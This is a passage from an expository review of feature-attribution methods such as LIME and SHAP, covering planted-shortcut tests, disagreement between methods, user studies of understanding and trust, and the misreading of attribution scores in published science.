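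A correct map would put nearly all of its attribution in the altered region. None of the five methods, which included LIME and SHAP, did this consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution in altered regions that covered 40% of the image. Random scores would have put 40% there. The maps also tended to reveal a watermark better when it was present than when its absence decided the prediction. These are clear failures of requirement 1, because the researchers knew what the networks relied on.

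Zhou and colleagues also altered beer reviews so that every article was "the" in one class and "a" in the other. A network classified over 97% of the reviews correctly. Many people treat a network's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to its internal summary of a text, as attributions. In this network, the articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Rationale models first select some of the words and then classify the text from those words alone. Nearly all of them selected the articles almost perfectly, but when half of each review contained uninformative articles, they sometimes selected those too.

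Developers may not know what shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a clue in X-rays and dog photographs, either a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They called a network flawed if adding the clue to other images made it predict the clue's class more than 85% of the time, and normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. The table gives their similarity scores for hand X-rays with the tag, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high.

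| Method | Flawed network, tag present: similarity to a map of the tag alone | Normal network, tag present: similarity to a map of the tag alone | Tag absent: similarity between the two networks' maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided BackProp | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the flawed network used it, but they also highlighted it for a network that did not use it, which fails requirement 6. In the dog photographs, gradient maps even matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) had already found that some methods are more prone to such false positives than others. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred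 background.

When the tag was absent, three of the methods produced different maps for the two networks. But a developer with only one network can't make that comparison and wouldn't know from the map to look for a tag.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a flawed classifier, the median was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned people about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. With the same kind of maps, the normal classifier had a median of 4, with or without a warning. The only group to reject the flawed classifier, with a median of 2, had been warned and saw scores for named concepts instead of pixels.

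Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that such maps contain more information than people can see. They also criticised the similarity scores, because heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 in their simulation, where a perfect map scores 1. They trained a second model to judge from a heat map whether a network relied on a shortcut. On pictures of simple shapes, the second model was right 72% to 83% of the time for networks it had not encountered before. In the shortcut's own class, it was right at least 84% of the time even when the picture didn't contain the shortcut.

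That is good evidence that the maps depend on what the network has learned. But developers can't use this approach to detect unknown shortcuts, because Cardozo and colleagues had to know each shortcut in advance to train 100 flawed and 100 normal networks for it. More practically, Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers train a model on a planted clue and check whether their chosen method finds it before they analyse a real model. This would help attributions meet requirement 7 (testability), at least for similar clues.

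### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all accepted that the numbers would differ, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. They were concerned when the methods gave different top features, a different order of features or opposite signs. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal where one method counted a bankruptcy in favour of the refusal and another counted it against.

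Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features of two explanations:

- Feature agreement is the share of top features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement counts only those in the same position.
- Sign agreement counts only those with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

Suppose one method's top three features are income (+), age (−) and debt (−), and another's are income (−), debt (−) and postcode (+). Feature agreement is 2/3, because income and debt are on both lists. Rank agreement is 1/3, since only income has the same position, and sign agreement is 1/3, since only debt has the same sign. Signed rank agreement is zero, since no feature has both the same position and the same sign. The other two measures compare how the methods order a set of features that the user chooses.

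The researchers applied six methods to models that predict defendants' risk of reoffending, assess credit risk, and classify news articles and photographs. For a network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

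Some of this disagreement is harmless. On the defendants' records, gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient times input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Gradients measure the effect of a small change in a feature, while gradient times input and integrated gradients measure the feature's contribution to the output. In Ancona and colleagues' example of the two investments, the two measures rank the features in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct. Disagreement violates requirement 6 only if the methods are supposed to measure the same thing.

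Users often have no way to decide between conflicting explanations. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. For many disputes, testing the model directly is a better option. For example, an analyst can remove a bankruptcy from a loan applicant's record and see whether the model still refuses the loan.

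*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree about them. This spares users conflicting explanations, but it changes the model, and methods that agree can still be wrong.

### Repeated runs and near-identical models

Even a single method can give different scores when an analyst repeats the procedure. LIME, for example, draws its variants at random. For the model f = x₁ × x₂, with each feature on in half of the variants, LIME's score for either feature is 1/2, with a standard error of about 0.5/√n for n variants. That is 0.05 with 100 variants and 0.007 with 5,000. In an additive model, the surrogate fits perfectly and this error disappears. Sampling noise is therefore a useful sign that a linear surrogate fits badly, but standard charts don't show it, which counts against LIME under requirement 7. The methods still disagreed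 when Krishna and colleagues used enough samples to make this noise negligible.

More sampling doesn't reduce variation that comes from training. Zhou and colleagues trained 11 networks from different random starting points on beer reviews where only the articles in the first half were informative. All 11 were more than 97% accurate. The informative articles received 16% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. Almost all of the attention went to these articles in the first network, but not in the others.

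Interventional SHAP scores are steadier than gradients when a model's outputs change slightly. Each score is an average of differences between outputs, so if the outputs of two models never differ by more than 0.01, their scores differ by at most 0.02. Gradients have no such limit. Adding 0.01 · sin(1000x) to a model changes its output by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 10. However, the limit on SHAP scores applies only if the two models' outputs are also close on artificial inputs. Models that agree on every real case can differ widely on artificial ones, as f = x₁ and f = 11x₁ − 10x₂ do when the two features are always equal in real data.

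Oh cites a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues in which many popular methods failed to give stable explanations. When the variation comes from training, each set of scores may still describe its own network correctly, but it fails requirement 5 (scope beyond the single case) because it doesn't carry over to another network trained on the same data. A model's owner can also manipulate its attributions, so reassuring results from an interested party need independent checking.

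### Attribution in large language models

Token attribution scores each input token (a word or piece of a word) by its effect on a large language model's output. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests these scores in two ways. The disruption test blanks out the highest-scoring tokens, which should sharply reduce the probability of the correct next token. The recovery test keeps only those tokens, which should largely preserve that probability.

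These are deletion tests without retraining, so they have the weakness that Hooker and colleagues identified. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares attribution methods on six language models. One of them, ReAgent, reduces the problem by replacing a token with plausible alternatives instead of a blank and measuring how the output changes.

The tests can also favour a method for the wrong reason. In some tests, a token's score sets the probability of keeping that token. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with higher scores overall then keeps more of the text, and may do better only because the model sees more of it. The paper proposes controlling how much information each method retains.

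A language model may also be able to produce the answer without the input. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests whether removing sentences from the input changes generated biographies. The effect is limited for every method, because models can produce plausible text from what they learned in training. Suppose a model takes someone's birthplace from a sentence in the prompt but would have given the same birthplace without it. Deleting the sentence changes nothing, so a correct attribution to it would appear to fail requirement 1.

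Some newer results are positive. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that masking the words that integrated gradients ranks highest causes large drops in accuracy on a hate-speech dataset, which suggests that the model relied on those words. The method identified explicit slurs and other toxic words but often missed words that mattered through their context, so it met requirement 1 only in part.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) combines token scores into a graph to account for how each token a language model writes depends on earlier ones. It compares these graphs with ordinary token attribution on the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families of language models. The graphs did better in all 40 tests on two question-answering datasets, and their average improvement was 11% on those tests and 16% on mathematics problems. They partly meet requirement 4 (parts and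 their organisation) because they can show how a response builds on its own earlier steps, but the parts are pieces of text, not components of the model. The comparison also shows only that the graphs are better than ordinary attribution, not that they are accurate.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds the objection to deletion tests into its definition of faithfulness. The definition has two conditions, which apply to a stated set of interventions, such as masking tokens:

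- Agreement: the scores predict the observed effects of the interventions to within a stated tolerance, ξ.
- Validity: the model's training covered inputs altered in the same way.

The first condition is similar to requirement 3 but adds an explicit margin of error. The second rules out masking as a test of faithfulness for any language model that was not trained on masked text.

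## Studies of what people learn from attributions

Someone who understands why a model gives its predictions should be able to predict what it will do in new cases and notice when it goes wrong. This follows from Woodward's condition that an explanation show what would happen if things were different. Scrambling weights and planting clues test an attribution against the model, but finding out whether readers learn anything from it requires an experiment with people. Some experiments measure tested understanding, such as how often people correctly predict a model's output, and others measure felt understanding, such as how strongly people agree that they understand the model.

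### Finding faults with LIME

Early results were encouraging. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people with no training in machine learning to choose between two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. The first relied partly on clues such as authors' names. It was 94.0% accurate on posts from the newsgroups it was trained on, but only 57.3% accurate on websites. The researchers trained the second after removing many of these clues from the data, and it was 88.6% accurate on the newsgroup posts and 69.0% accurate on the websites. After seeing LIME's top six words for each of six texts, most people picked the second classifier, whereas accuracy on the newsgroup posts alone would have favored the first.

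In another experiment, ten people marked words in the explanations that the worse classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words, showed the new explanations to more people, and repeated the process. After three rounds of less than four minutes each, the classifiers did much better on the outside websites.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow misclassified as a wolf and a wolf without snow misclassified as a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a feature it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow or the background.

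No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. Snow is also easy to see and name, and attributions helped less when Adebayo and colleagues planted clues that people had no reason to suspect. But the first two experiments didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanations, because the researchers could check people's choices against the classifiers' accuracy on new texts.

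### Predicting the model in new cases

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested prediction directly. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed about 240 for each of three image tasks. Each person studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times. Some people saw attribution maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, because a map might give away the answer. The score for a method is

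utility = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

averaged over the three sessions. A control group saw maps of whatever stood out in each image, which the researchers computed without using the model. The table gives the accuracy of people's predictions in the last session.

| Task | No map | Map that ignores the model | Most successful attribution map |
|---|---|---|---|
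| Huskies and wolves, with a biased model | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% (GradCAM) |
| Leaves from two plant families | 78.6% | 80.2% | 86.3% (SmoothGrad) |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 58.8% | 48.5% | 62.6% (gradient times input) |

Across all the sessions, three of the six attribution methods gave a significant benefit in the husky task, three did in the leaf task, and none did in the fox task. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit in the fox task, but not one close to the size of GradCAM's in the husky task.

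Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps show where to look but not what to look for. In the husky task, a highlighted patch of snow is enough to show what the model is using. But if a map highlights a fox's ear, the reader still doesn't know whether the model responds to its shape, size or colour. Consistent with this, the maps were less useful when an automated measure rated the highlighted regions of the two classes as similar. But the three tasks differ in many other ways, so the similarity may not be the reason.

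A method's faithfulness score in a deletion test poorly predicted whether the method helped people. In the tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had the best scores. But the methods' maps also looked different, and a faithful map can be hard to read.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed that difficulty by using heat maps that looked alike but differed in correctness. The study showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve's class depended on one place, where a peak meant class A and a valley meant class B. That place changed from curve to curve and was surrounded by random peaks and valleys of similar size. The heat maps covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right place, depending on the participant's group. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's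 answer for 20 more, with the heat map still visible.

Average accuracy was 69.0% with fully correct maps, 62.5% with maps that were 85% correct, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was clearly lower with 70% correct maps than with fully correct ones, but the experiment didn't establish whether 85% correct maps were also worse. Small gains on a faithfulness benchmark may therefore make no difference to users, and a map that is 70% correct can be nearly useless to them.

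Of the 51 people who had correct heat maps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, which someone guessing would do about 0.6% of the time. Many of the others scored close to chance. When asked what rule the AI used, only 12 of the 23 could name it. Nine described a wrong rule, such as a general trend in the curve, and two described none. The other 11 may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words, or learned to use the heat map without understanding the AI.

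### Data scientists and SHAP charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, whose curves they could read directly. The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average.

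The data scientists noticed an average of 2.5 problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four questioned the jump in predicted income at age 38. One SHAP user checked the ages with a separate statistical test, got the same pattern and concluded, "All's good!" The chart correctly described both the model and the data, but they contained the same error, and the user mistakenly treated their agreement as evidence about real incomes.

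Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, which shows they paid some attention to the content. But they found the explanations just as reasonable as the others did, and were just as willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not.

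SHAP users read their charts less accurately than users of the additive model and found the work more demanding. This supports using models that people can read directly, although both groups overtrusted the tools. Nobody worked without a tool, so the studies can't show whether SHAP made people better or worse at finding problems.

More experience may not help people read SHAP charts. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave SHAP charts to 23 data scientists and asked them ten questions about a model of survival on the *Titanic*. The 11 novices answered 80.9% correctly and the 12 experts 74.2%, and both groups' confidence was about 6 out of 7. With such small groups, the gap in scores could easily be chance. Naqvi and colleagues attributed it to working style, since novices studied every chart while experts skimmed them to check their own hypotheses. Novices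 were better at reading the charts but more at risk of relying on them too much.

### Accepting advice whether it is right or wrong

An explanation could also help people decide when to overrule a model. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this by asking people to classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative and to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 people. For the reviews, the AI was right 42 times out of 50, about as often as people working alone.

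On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than people or the AI did alone. Adding LIME's highlights for the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not a significant change. Explanations had no significant benefit on the other two tasks either.

Explanations had two opposite effects that the averages don't show. People who saw an explanation of the AI's answer were more likely to accept that answer, whether it was right or wrong. They therefore tended to do better when the AI was right and, on the beer reviews and law questions, worse when it was wrong. The law questions used expert-written sentences instead of attributions, so the problem is not specific to LIME. In a pilot study, the problem was weaker when the highlights also marked words that counted against the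 AI's answer, as standard LIME and SHAP charts do.

Readers can miss a model's errors even when the highlights are accurate. For example, if a model calls a review positive because of its cheerful first sentence, LIME may correctly highlight that sentence. A reader can take the highlight as a reason to agree with the model and miss the complaint at the end of the review.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports the largest recent test of SHAP in a working environment, with 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. They saw a model's risk score either alone or with a chart from one of eight versions of SHAP. None of the versions reliably made their decisions more accurate. With the version they found clearest, the odds of a correct decision were 1.19 times the odds without a chart. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a useful gain is still possible.

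Conditional SHAP raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, and two other versions raised them by about half. Ordinary interventional SHAP raised them by only 11%, which could be due to chance. The researchers warn of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it. Higher confidence is a reason to suspect this bias, but Bansal and colleagues provide stronger evidence by comparing people's decisions when the AI was right with their decisions when it was wrong.

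### The feeling of understanding

People can feel that they understand a system after an explanation with no content. In a psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the researcher had only a few copies to make, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 94% if told the researcher was in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies".

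*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted this to a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for their mother, who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group got empty explanations, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Another got real ones, which mentioned calories and the system's certainty.

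| Number of people out of 10 | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it reached its results | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups were very small, and the explanations were sentences rather than attribution scores. The effect also isn't universal. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's prediction. Fewer of those people followed the AI, and most people tended to follow their own intuition. People may be harder to sway about a song they have an opinion on than about a calorie-counting app they don't understand.

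The gap between felt and tested understanding is better documented for heat maps. In the experiment with the curves, 59% of people with fully correct maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% of those with the least correct maps, who predicted barely better than chance. People's ratings of their understanding were weakly to moderately correlated with their accuracy when the maps were fully correct, and mostly unrelated to it otherwise. Baer and colleagues point out that ratings may therefore be least informative where they matter most, because users with a bad explanation can't tell that it is bad from how well they feel they understand the AI.

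The difference between feeling that one understands and actually understanding also matters for decisions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) studied an assistant that explains an AI's advice in conversation. Greater trust and felt understanding partly accounted for people's over-reliance on the AI. People who did better on a test of how the features mattered also made better decisions with the AI. These are correlations, and more careful people may do better on both the test and the decisions.

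Trust is therefore a poor measure of an explanation. Afroogh and colleagues treat users' trust as the main aim of explainable AI, following a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA launched in 2016. But the nutrition app's empty explanations earned almost as much trust as the real ones. Ribeiro and colleagues used a better measure in the husky experiment, where an explanation succeeded if people stopped trusting a bad classifier.

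### True but useless, false but useful

A user study can't establish whether an explanation is true, because even an accurate one, such as a full printout of a network's weights, can fail to help a reader. When people fail to learn from an attribution, the problem may be the scores, the chart that presents them, or the time people had to study it. Colin and colleagues gave people 15 training images, but a biologist who spends months with a model might learn more from the same maps.

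People can also predict a model's answers correctly from a false account of how it works. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier labelled a photograph "wolf" if it had snow or another light background at the bottom. Someone who concluded that the classifier recognised snow would predict its answers correctly for almost any winter scene, and would be wrong only about images such as a husky on pale sand. To expose such a mistake, researchers have to include test cases where the true and false accounts lead to different predictions.

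The simulated AI in the curve experiment was never wrong, so a heat map that was correct about the AI was also correct about the curves. Real models can be wrong, or right for bad reasons. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, which would show whether people notice flawed reasoning when an accurate explanation reveals it.

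## How attributions are used in published science and in deployed systems

In many published studies, researchers train a model, run SHAP on it and then describe the scores as facts about customers or patients. The scores may describe the model correctly and still mislead, because the researchers are trying to learn about the world rather than the model.

### How often researchers read scores as facts about the world

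*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos et al., 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP (94%), LIME (13%) or both. Nearly all the papers ranked features by importance, and three quarters also stated whether a feature's effect was positive or negative. Both kinds of claim are legitimate if they concern the model's predictions, but 42.5% of the papers applied them to real outcomes, for example by treating SHAP scores as evidence of which smartphone features customers prefer or what makes hotel guests satisfied.

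The share was 77 of 181 papers overall. It was only 16.1% (9 of 56) in leading journals, compared with about 54% among the other 125 papers.

The count by Wang and colleagues also includes claims that a feature is merely associated with the outcome, so it is not a count of causal errors. A claim that customers with a certain feature are more likely to leave, for example, may well be true, and anyone with the data can check it without a model.

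Researchers also overinterpret data without SHAP, and did so before it existed. Silicon Canals reports that Calvin Isch and colleagues studied 194,631 social science papers that relied on data from a single point in time. In 46.3% of them, the title or abstract described the results in causal language. The rate was about 20% from 1980 to 2000 and over 60% by 2024. The two studies use different criteria, so their percentages aren't comparable.

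Reviews in medicine tend to report how often researchers use these methods, but not how they interpret them. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* covers 76 publications and reports a tenfold increase since a 2020 review in publications using post-hoc methods that work with any model. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found 64 sepsis studies that reported explanations. Most ranked features across all patients, and few connected the results to treatment decisions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology* states that people commonly overinterpret SHAP and LIME, but gives no count.

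Some medical papers warn readers not to treat feature attributions as causal. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline* ranks age, sex and high blood pressure as the top three features in a model that predicts calcium deposits in the coronary arteries, and gives this warning partly because correlated features can share credit. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* gives a similar warning about embryo quality and a woman's age in a model of live births after fertility treatment. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, which is about brain haemorrhage, puts its warning under the heading "SHAP and causal inference analysis", which itself encourages a causal reading.

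*Rule of Thumb* (2026) estimates that at least 4.9% of the natural and social science papers in its search used explanations of a model to learn about the phenomenon being modeled. The researchers read 111 papers themselves and found that 56 used explainable AI, and 39 of those used SHAP.

### Whether the scores match the process behind the data

Wang and colleagues also tested how often such readings would be correct. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, varying the number of features, the correlations between them, and the number of curved effects and interactions. For each dataset they trained several kinds of model and explained the most accurate one.

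Their direction test changes one feature and checks whether its attribution implies a change in the same direction as the true outcome. Their strength test compares two rankings of the n features by importance, one from the trained model and one from the true process:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dⱼ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here dⱼ is the difference between feature j's two ranks. If there are five features and the model's ranking swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8.

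SHAP and LIME often did well on average but much worse in some cases, even when the model predicted accurately. The main cause was correlation between features, which lets equally accurate models rely on different features. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect.

For SHAP, the strength test defines "true importance" as the SHAP scores of the true process. It therefore measures how far the trained model departs from that process, not whether SHAP is a sensible measure of importance.

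Wang and colleagues suggest explaining several equally accurate models and checking whether the explanations agree. In their simulations, agreement was a good sign that the scores matched the true process, especially for the strength of effects. However, the simulated outcomes depended only on the measured features and noise. If a barometer reading is the only feature in a storm forecast, the explanations of all accurate models will attribute the forecast entirely to that reading, so their agreement will not show what causes storms.

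A test on a real model had a worse result, but one that is harder to interpret. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* applied SHAP to a regression model of hospital readmission or death and reports that the scores were very different from the explanation given by the model's coefficients. But SHAP scores and coefficients are different quantities even in a linear model, so they can differ even when both are correct.

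Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should use attributions to propose hypotheses, not to confirm them.

### The warning in SHAP's own documentation

SHAP's co-inventor Scott Lundberg gives much the same advice in his article with Dillon and colleagues about the subscription service. They write that "making correlations transparent does not make them causal".

Prediction tasks differ from causal tasks. A finance team that wants to forecast revenue can safely rely on the correlation between bug reports and renewal. Problems arise when another team uses the same model to decide what to change. Nobody would add bugs to increase renewals, but the equally false suggestion to spend more on advertising sounds sensible, so a company might act on it.

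The SHAP software offers a partial check, a tree diagram that groups features carrying overlapping information about the outcome. In the simulation, it groups advertising with monthly usage and recent upgrades, a sign that the model may be using advertising as a proxy for them. The state of the economy appears apart from the other features. But the diagram can't show how much each customer needs the product, because nobody measured that. Dillon and colleagues say that an ordinary predictive model gives causal results only for features that are independent of both the other features and any unmeasured confounders. Such features are uncommon unless the data includes experiments.

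### Lung-cancer trials and criteria that score zero

Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study who should be allowed into clinical trials. Their software, Trial Pathfinder, uses health records to imitate completed trials of treatments for non-small-cell lung cancer. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains that each eligibility criterion's Shapley value is its average effect on the hazard ratio over all combinations of the other criteria. The hazard ratio is the death rate among treated patients divided by the rate in the comparison group, so a value below 1 favours the treatment.

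*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* quotes Liu and colleagues' conclusion that criteria with Shapley values near zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival". That doesn't follow, as an invented example with two criteria shows:

| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.70 |
| B only | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.85 |

The Shapley value of A is

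½(0.70 − 0.80) + ½(0.85 − 0.75) = 0

But dropping A from a trial that applies both criteria would lower the hazard ratio from 0.85 to 0.75. *Null importance* (2026) adds that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends on how the analyst defines the value of a set of players.

The study's practical conclusion has better support, because Liu and colleagues relaxed the criteria and recalculated the hazard ratio. According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, this doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05. (*The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* calls the change an increase, but Liu and colleagues reported a decrease.) The recalculation tests the relaxed criteria as a group, regardless of their Shapley values, but doesn't show that each criterion is harmless.

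It also relies on records of patients whose doctors chose their treatment, so a randomised trial with the broader criteria would be a stronger test. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* discusses the finding that hazard ratios varied little with the criteria. It suggests that something else, such as doctors choosing healthier patients for trials, may help explain why patients in trials do better than patients in ordinary care.

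### Highlighted words in radiology texts

Afroogh and colleagues give the example of a language model that chose protocols for brain scans. The words highlighted by the attribution left out clinically decisive concepts. Either the model ignored those concepts, or it used them and the attribution failed to show it.

Researchers could decide between them by changing only the decisive concept in a request, for example from a suspected stroke to a suspected tumour, in cases where the correct protocol would differ. If the model's choice stayed the same, the attribution would have exposed a real fault in the model; otherwise, it would have missed something the model used.

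Agreement with experts needs the same kind of check. *Accurate and Reliable Classification of Unstructured Reports on Their Diagnostic Goal* found that the words SHAP and LIME highlighted in MRI reports largely matched a radiologist's lists. This makes the explanations plausible, but a method that picked out medical terms without using the model might match the lists too.

*Explaining transformer-based classification of radiology reports* applied SHAP to five models for detecting small vessel disease, a condition of the brain's small arteries. All five classified 364 of 408 reports correctly. "No" was one of the most informative words for reports without the disease, which the researchers take as evidence that the models are sensitive to negation. But a model could have learned that "no" is more common in normal reports without connecting it to the word that follows. One could test this by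 moving the "no" from one finding to another within a report and checking whether the prediction changes.

### Shortcuts that researchers confirmed

Two well-known successes included tests of this kind. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to examine an image classifier trained on photographs from a public competition. For many horse pictures, the method concentrated the relevance on a photographer's tag in a corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag, so the classifier had learned to use it.

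The researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The map alone would have been weaker evidence. Adebayo and colleagues later found that maps can highlight a tag even when the network doesn't rely on it.

Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee studied networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The X-rays of people with and without the disease came from different sources, so a network could score well by recognising the source. The networks were accurate on X-rays from their training sources but much less accurate on X-rays from other hospitals. Attribution maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the images and the text markers that label the left or right side of the body.

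The drop in accuracy showed that something was wrong, and the maps suggested what it might be. The researchers then swapped text markers between X-rays and measured the change in the networks' outputs. They also trained other networks to alter an X-ray until the classifier's prediction changed, which gave them a second way to see what the classifier responded to.

Both discoveries are about models and their training data, not about horses or COVID-19. Attributions are better suited to this kind of discovery, and even Afroogh and colleagues accept that explainability tools are useful for debugging.

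### Boge and Mosig's defence

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that attributions can also help explain the world. In their view, the output of explainable AI can lead to genuine scientific understanding when it is part of a wider research process, but only if it yields explanations that researchers can test. They don't claim that a SHAP chart is normally an explanation by itself.

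Scurvy illustrates the value of explanation. The British navy began giving sailors lemons in 1797, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed, and nobody knew why. The identification of vitamin C in 1933 explained the failures. Boiling the juice, storing it in copper, and replacing Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes had all weakened the remedy. Knowing the cause also allowed manufacturers to make the vitamin cheaply.

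Boge and Mosig separate two aims of explainable AI. In the narrow sense, it explains how a model works. In the broad sense, it can also reveal what the model has learned from the data. LIME can serve both aims. By contrast, particle physicists have used data planing, which removes particular information from the data and checks whether the model still performs well. This shows which information the model uses, but not how the model works inside.

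Their route from a model to an explanation has three steps:

1. An attribution method shows in a readable form what the model uses.
2. Researchers combine this with what they already know about the subject to form an explanatory hypothesis.
3. They derive a prediction from the hypothesis and test it with evidence from outside the model's original data.

The evidence should favour the hypothesis over its rivals. To say how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E, given background knowledge B, Boge and Mosig use a formula from Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger:

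[ P(H | E, B) − P(H | not E, B) ] / [ P(H | E, B) + P(H | not E, B) ]

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that H is irrelevant to E. Suppose two rival hypotheses are equally likely at first and one of them must be true. If E has a 95% chance under the first and a 5% chance under the second, the first has an explanatory power of 0.9 and the second −0.9.

The formula cannot replace an account of causation because it doesn't distinguish causes from symptoms. In the earlier barometer example, the reading dropped on 90% of stormy days and about 3% of other days. A drop in the reading therefore has a power of about 0.93 as an explanation of a storm, although it doesn't cause the storm. Boge and Mosig partly avoid this problem by requiring that the hypothesis already count as explanatory on at least one philosophical account.

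They examine three cases from the life sciences, and only the last meets all their conditions:

- David Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise images of tumour tissue and used activation maps to show which regions mattered. They then compared the maps with a stain that pathologists use to identify tumours, and the results were consistent. This was a real test, but it explained the model's predictions and revealed nothing new about cancer.
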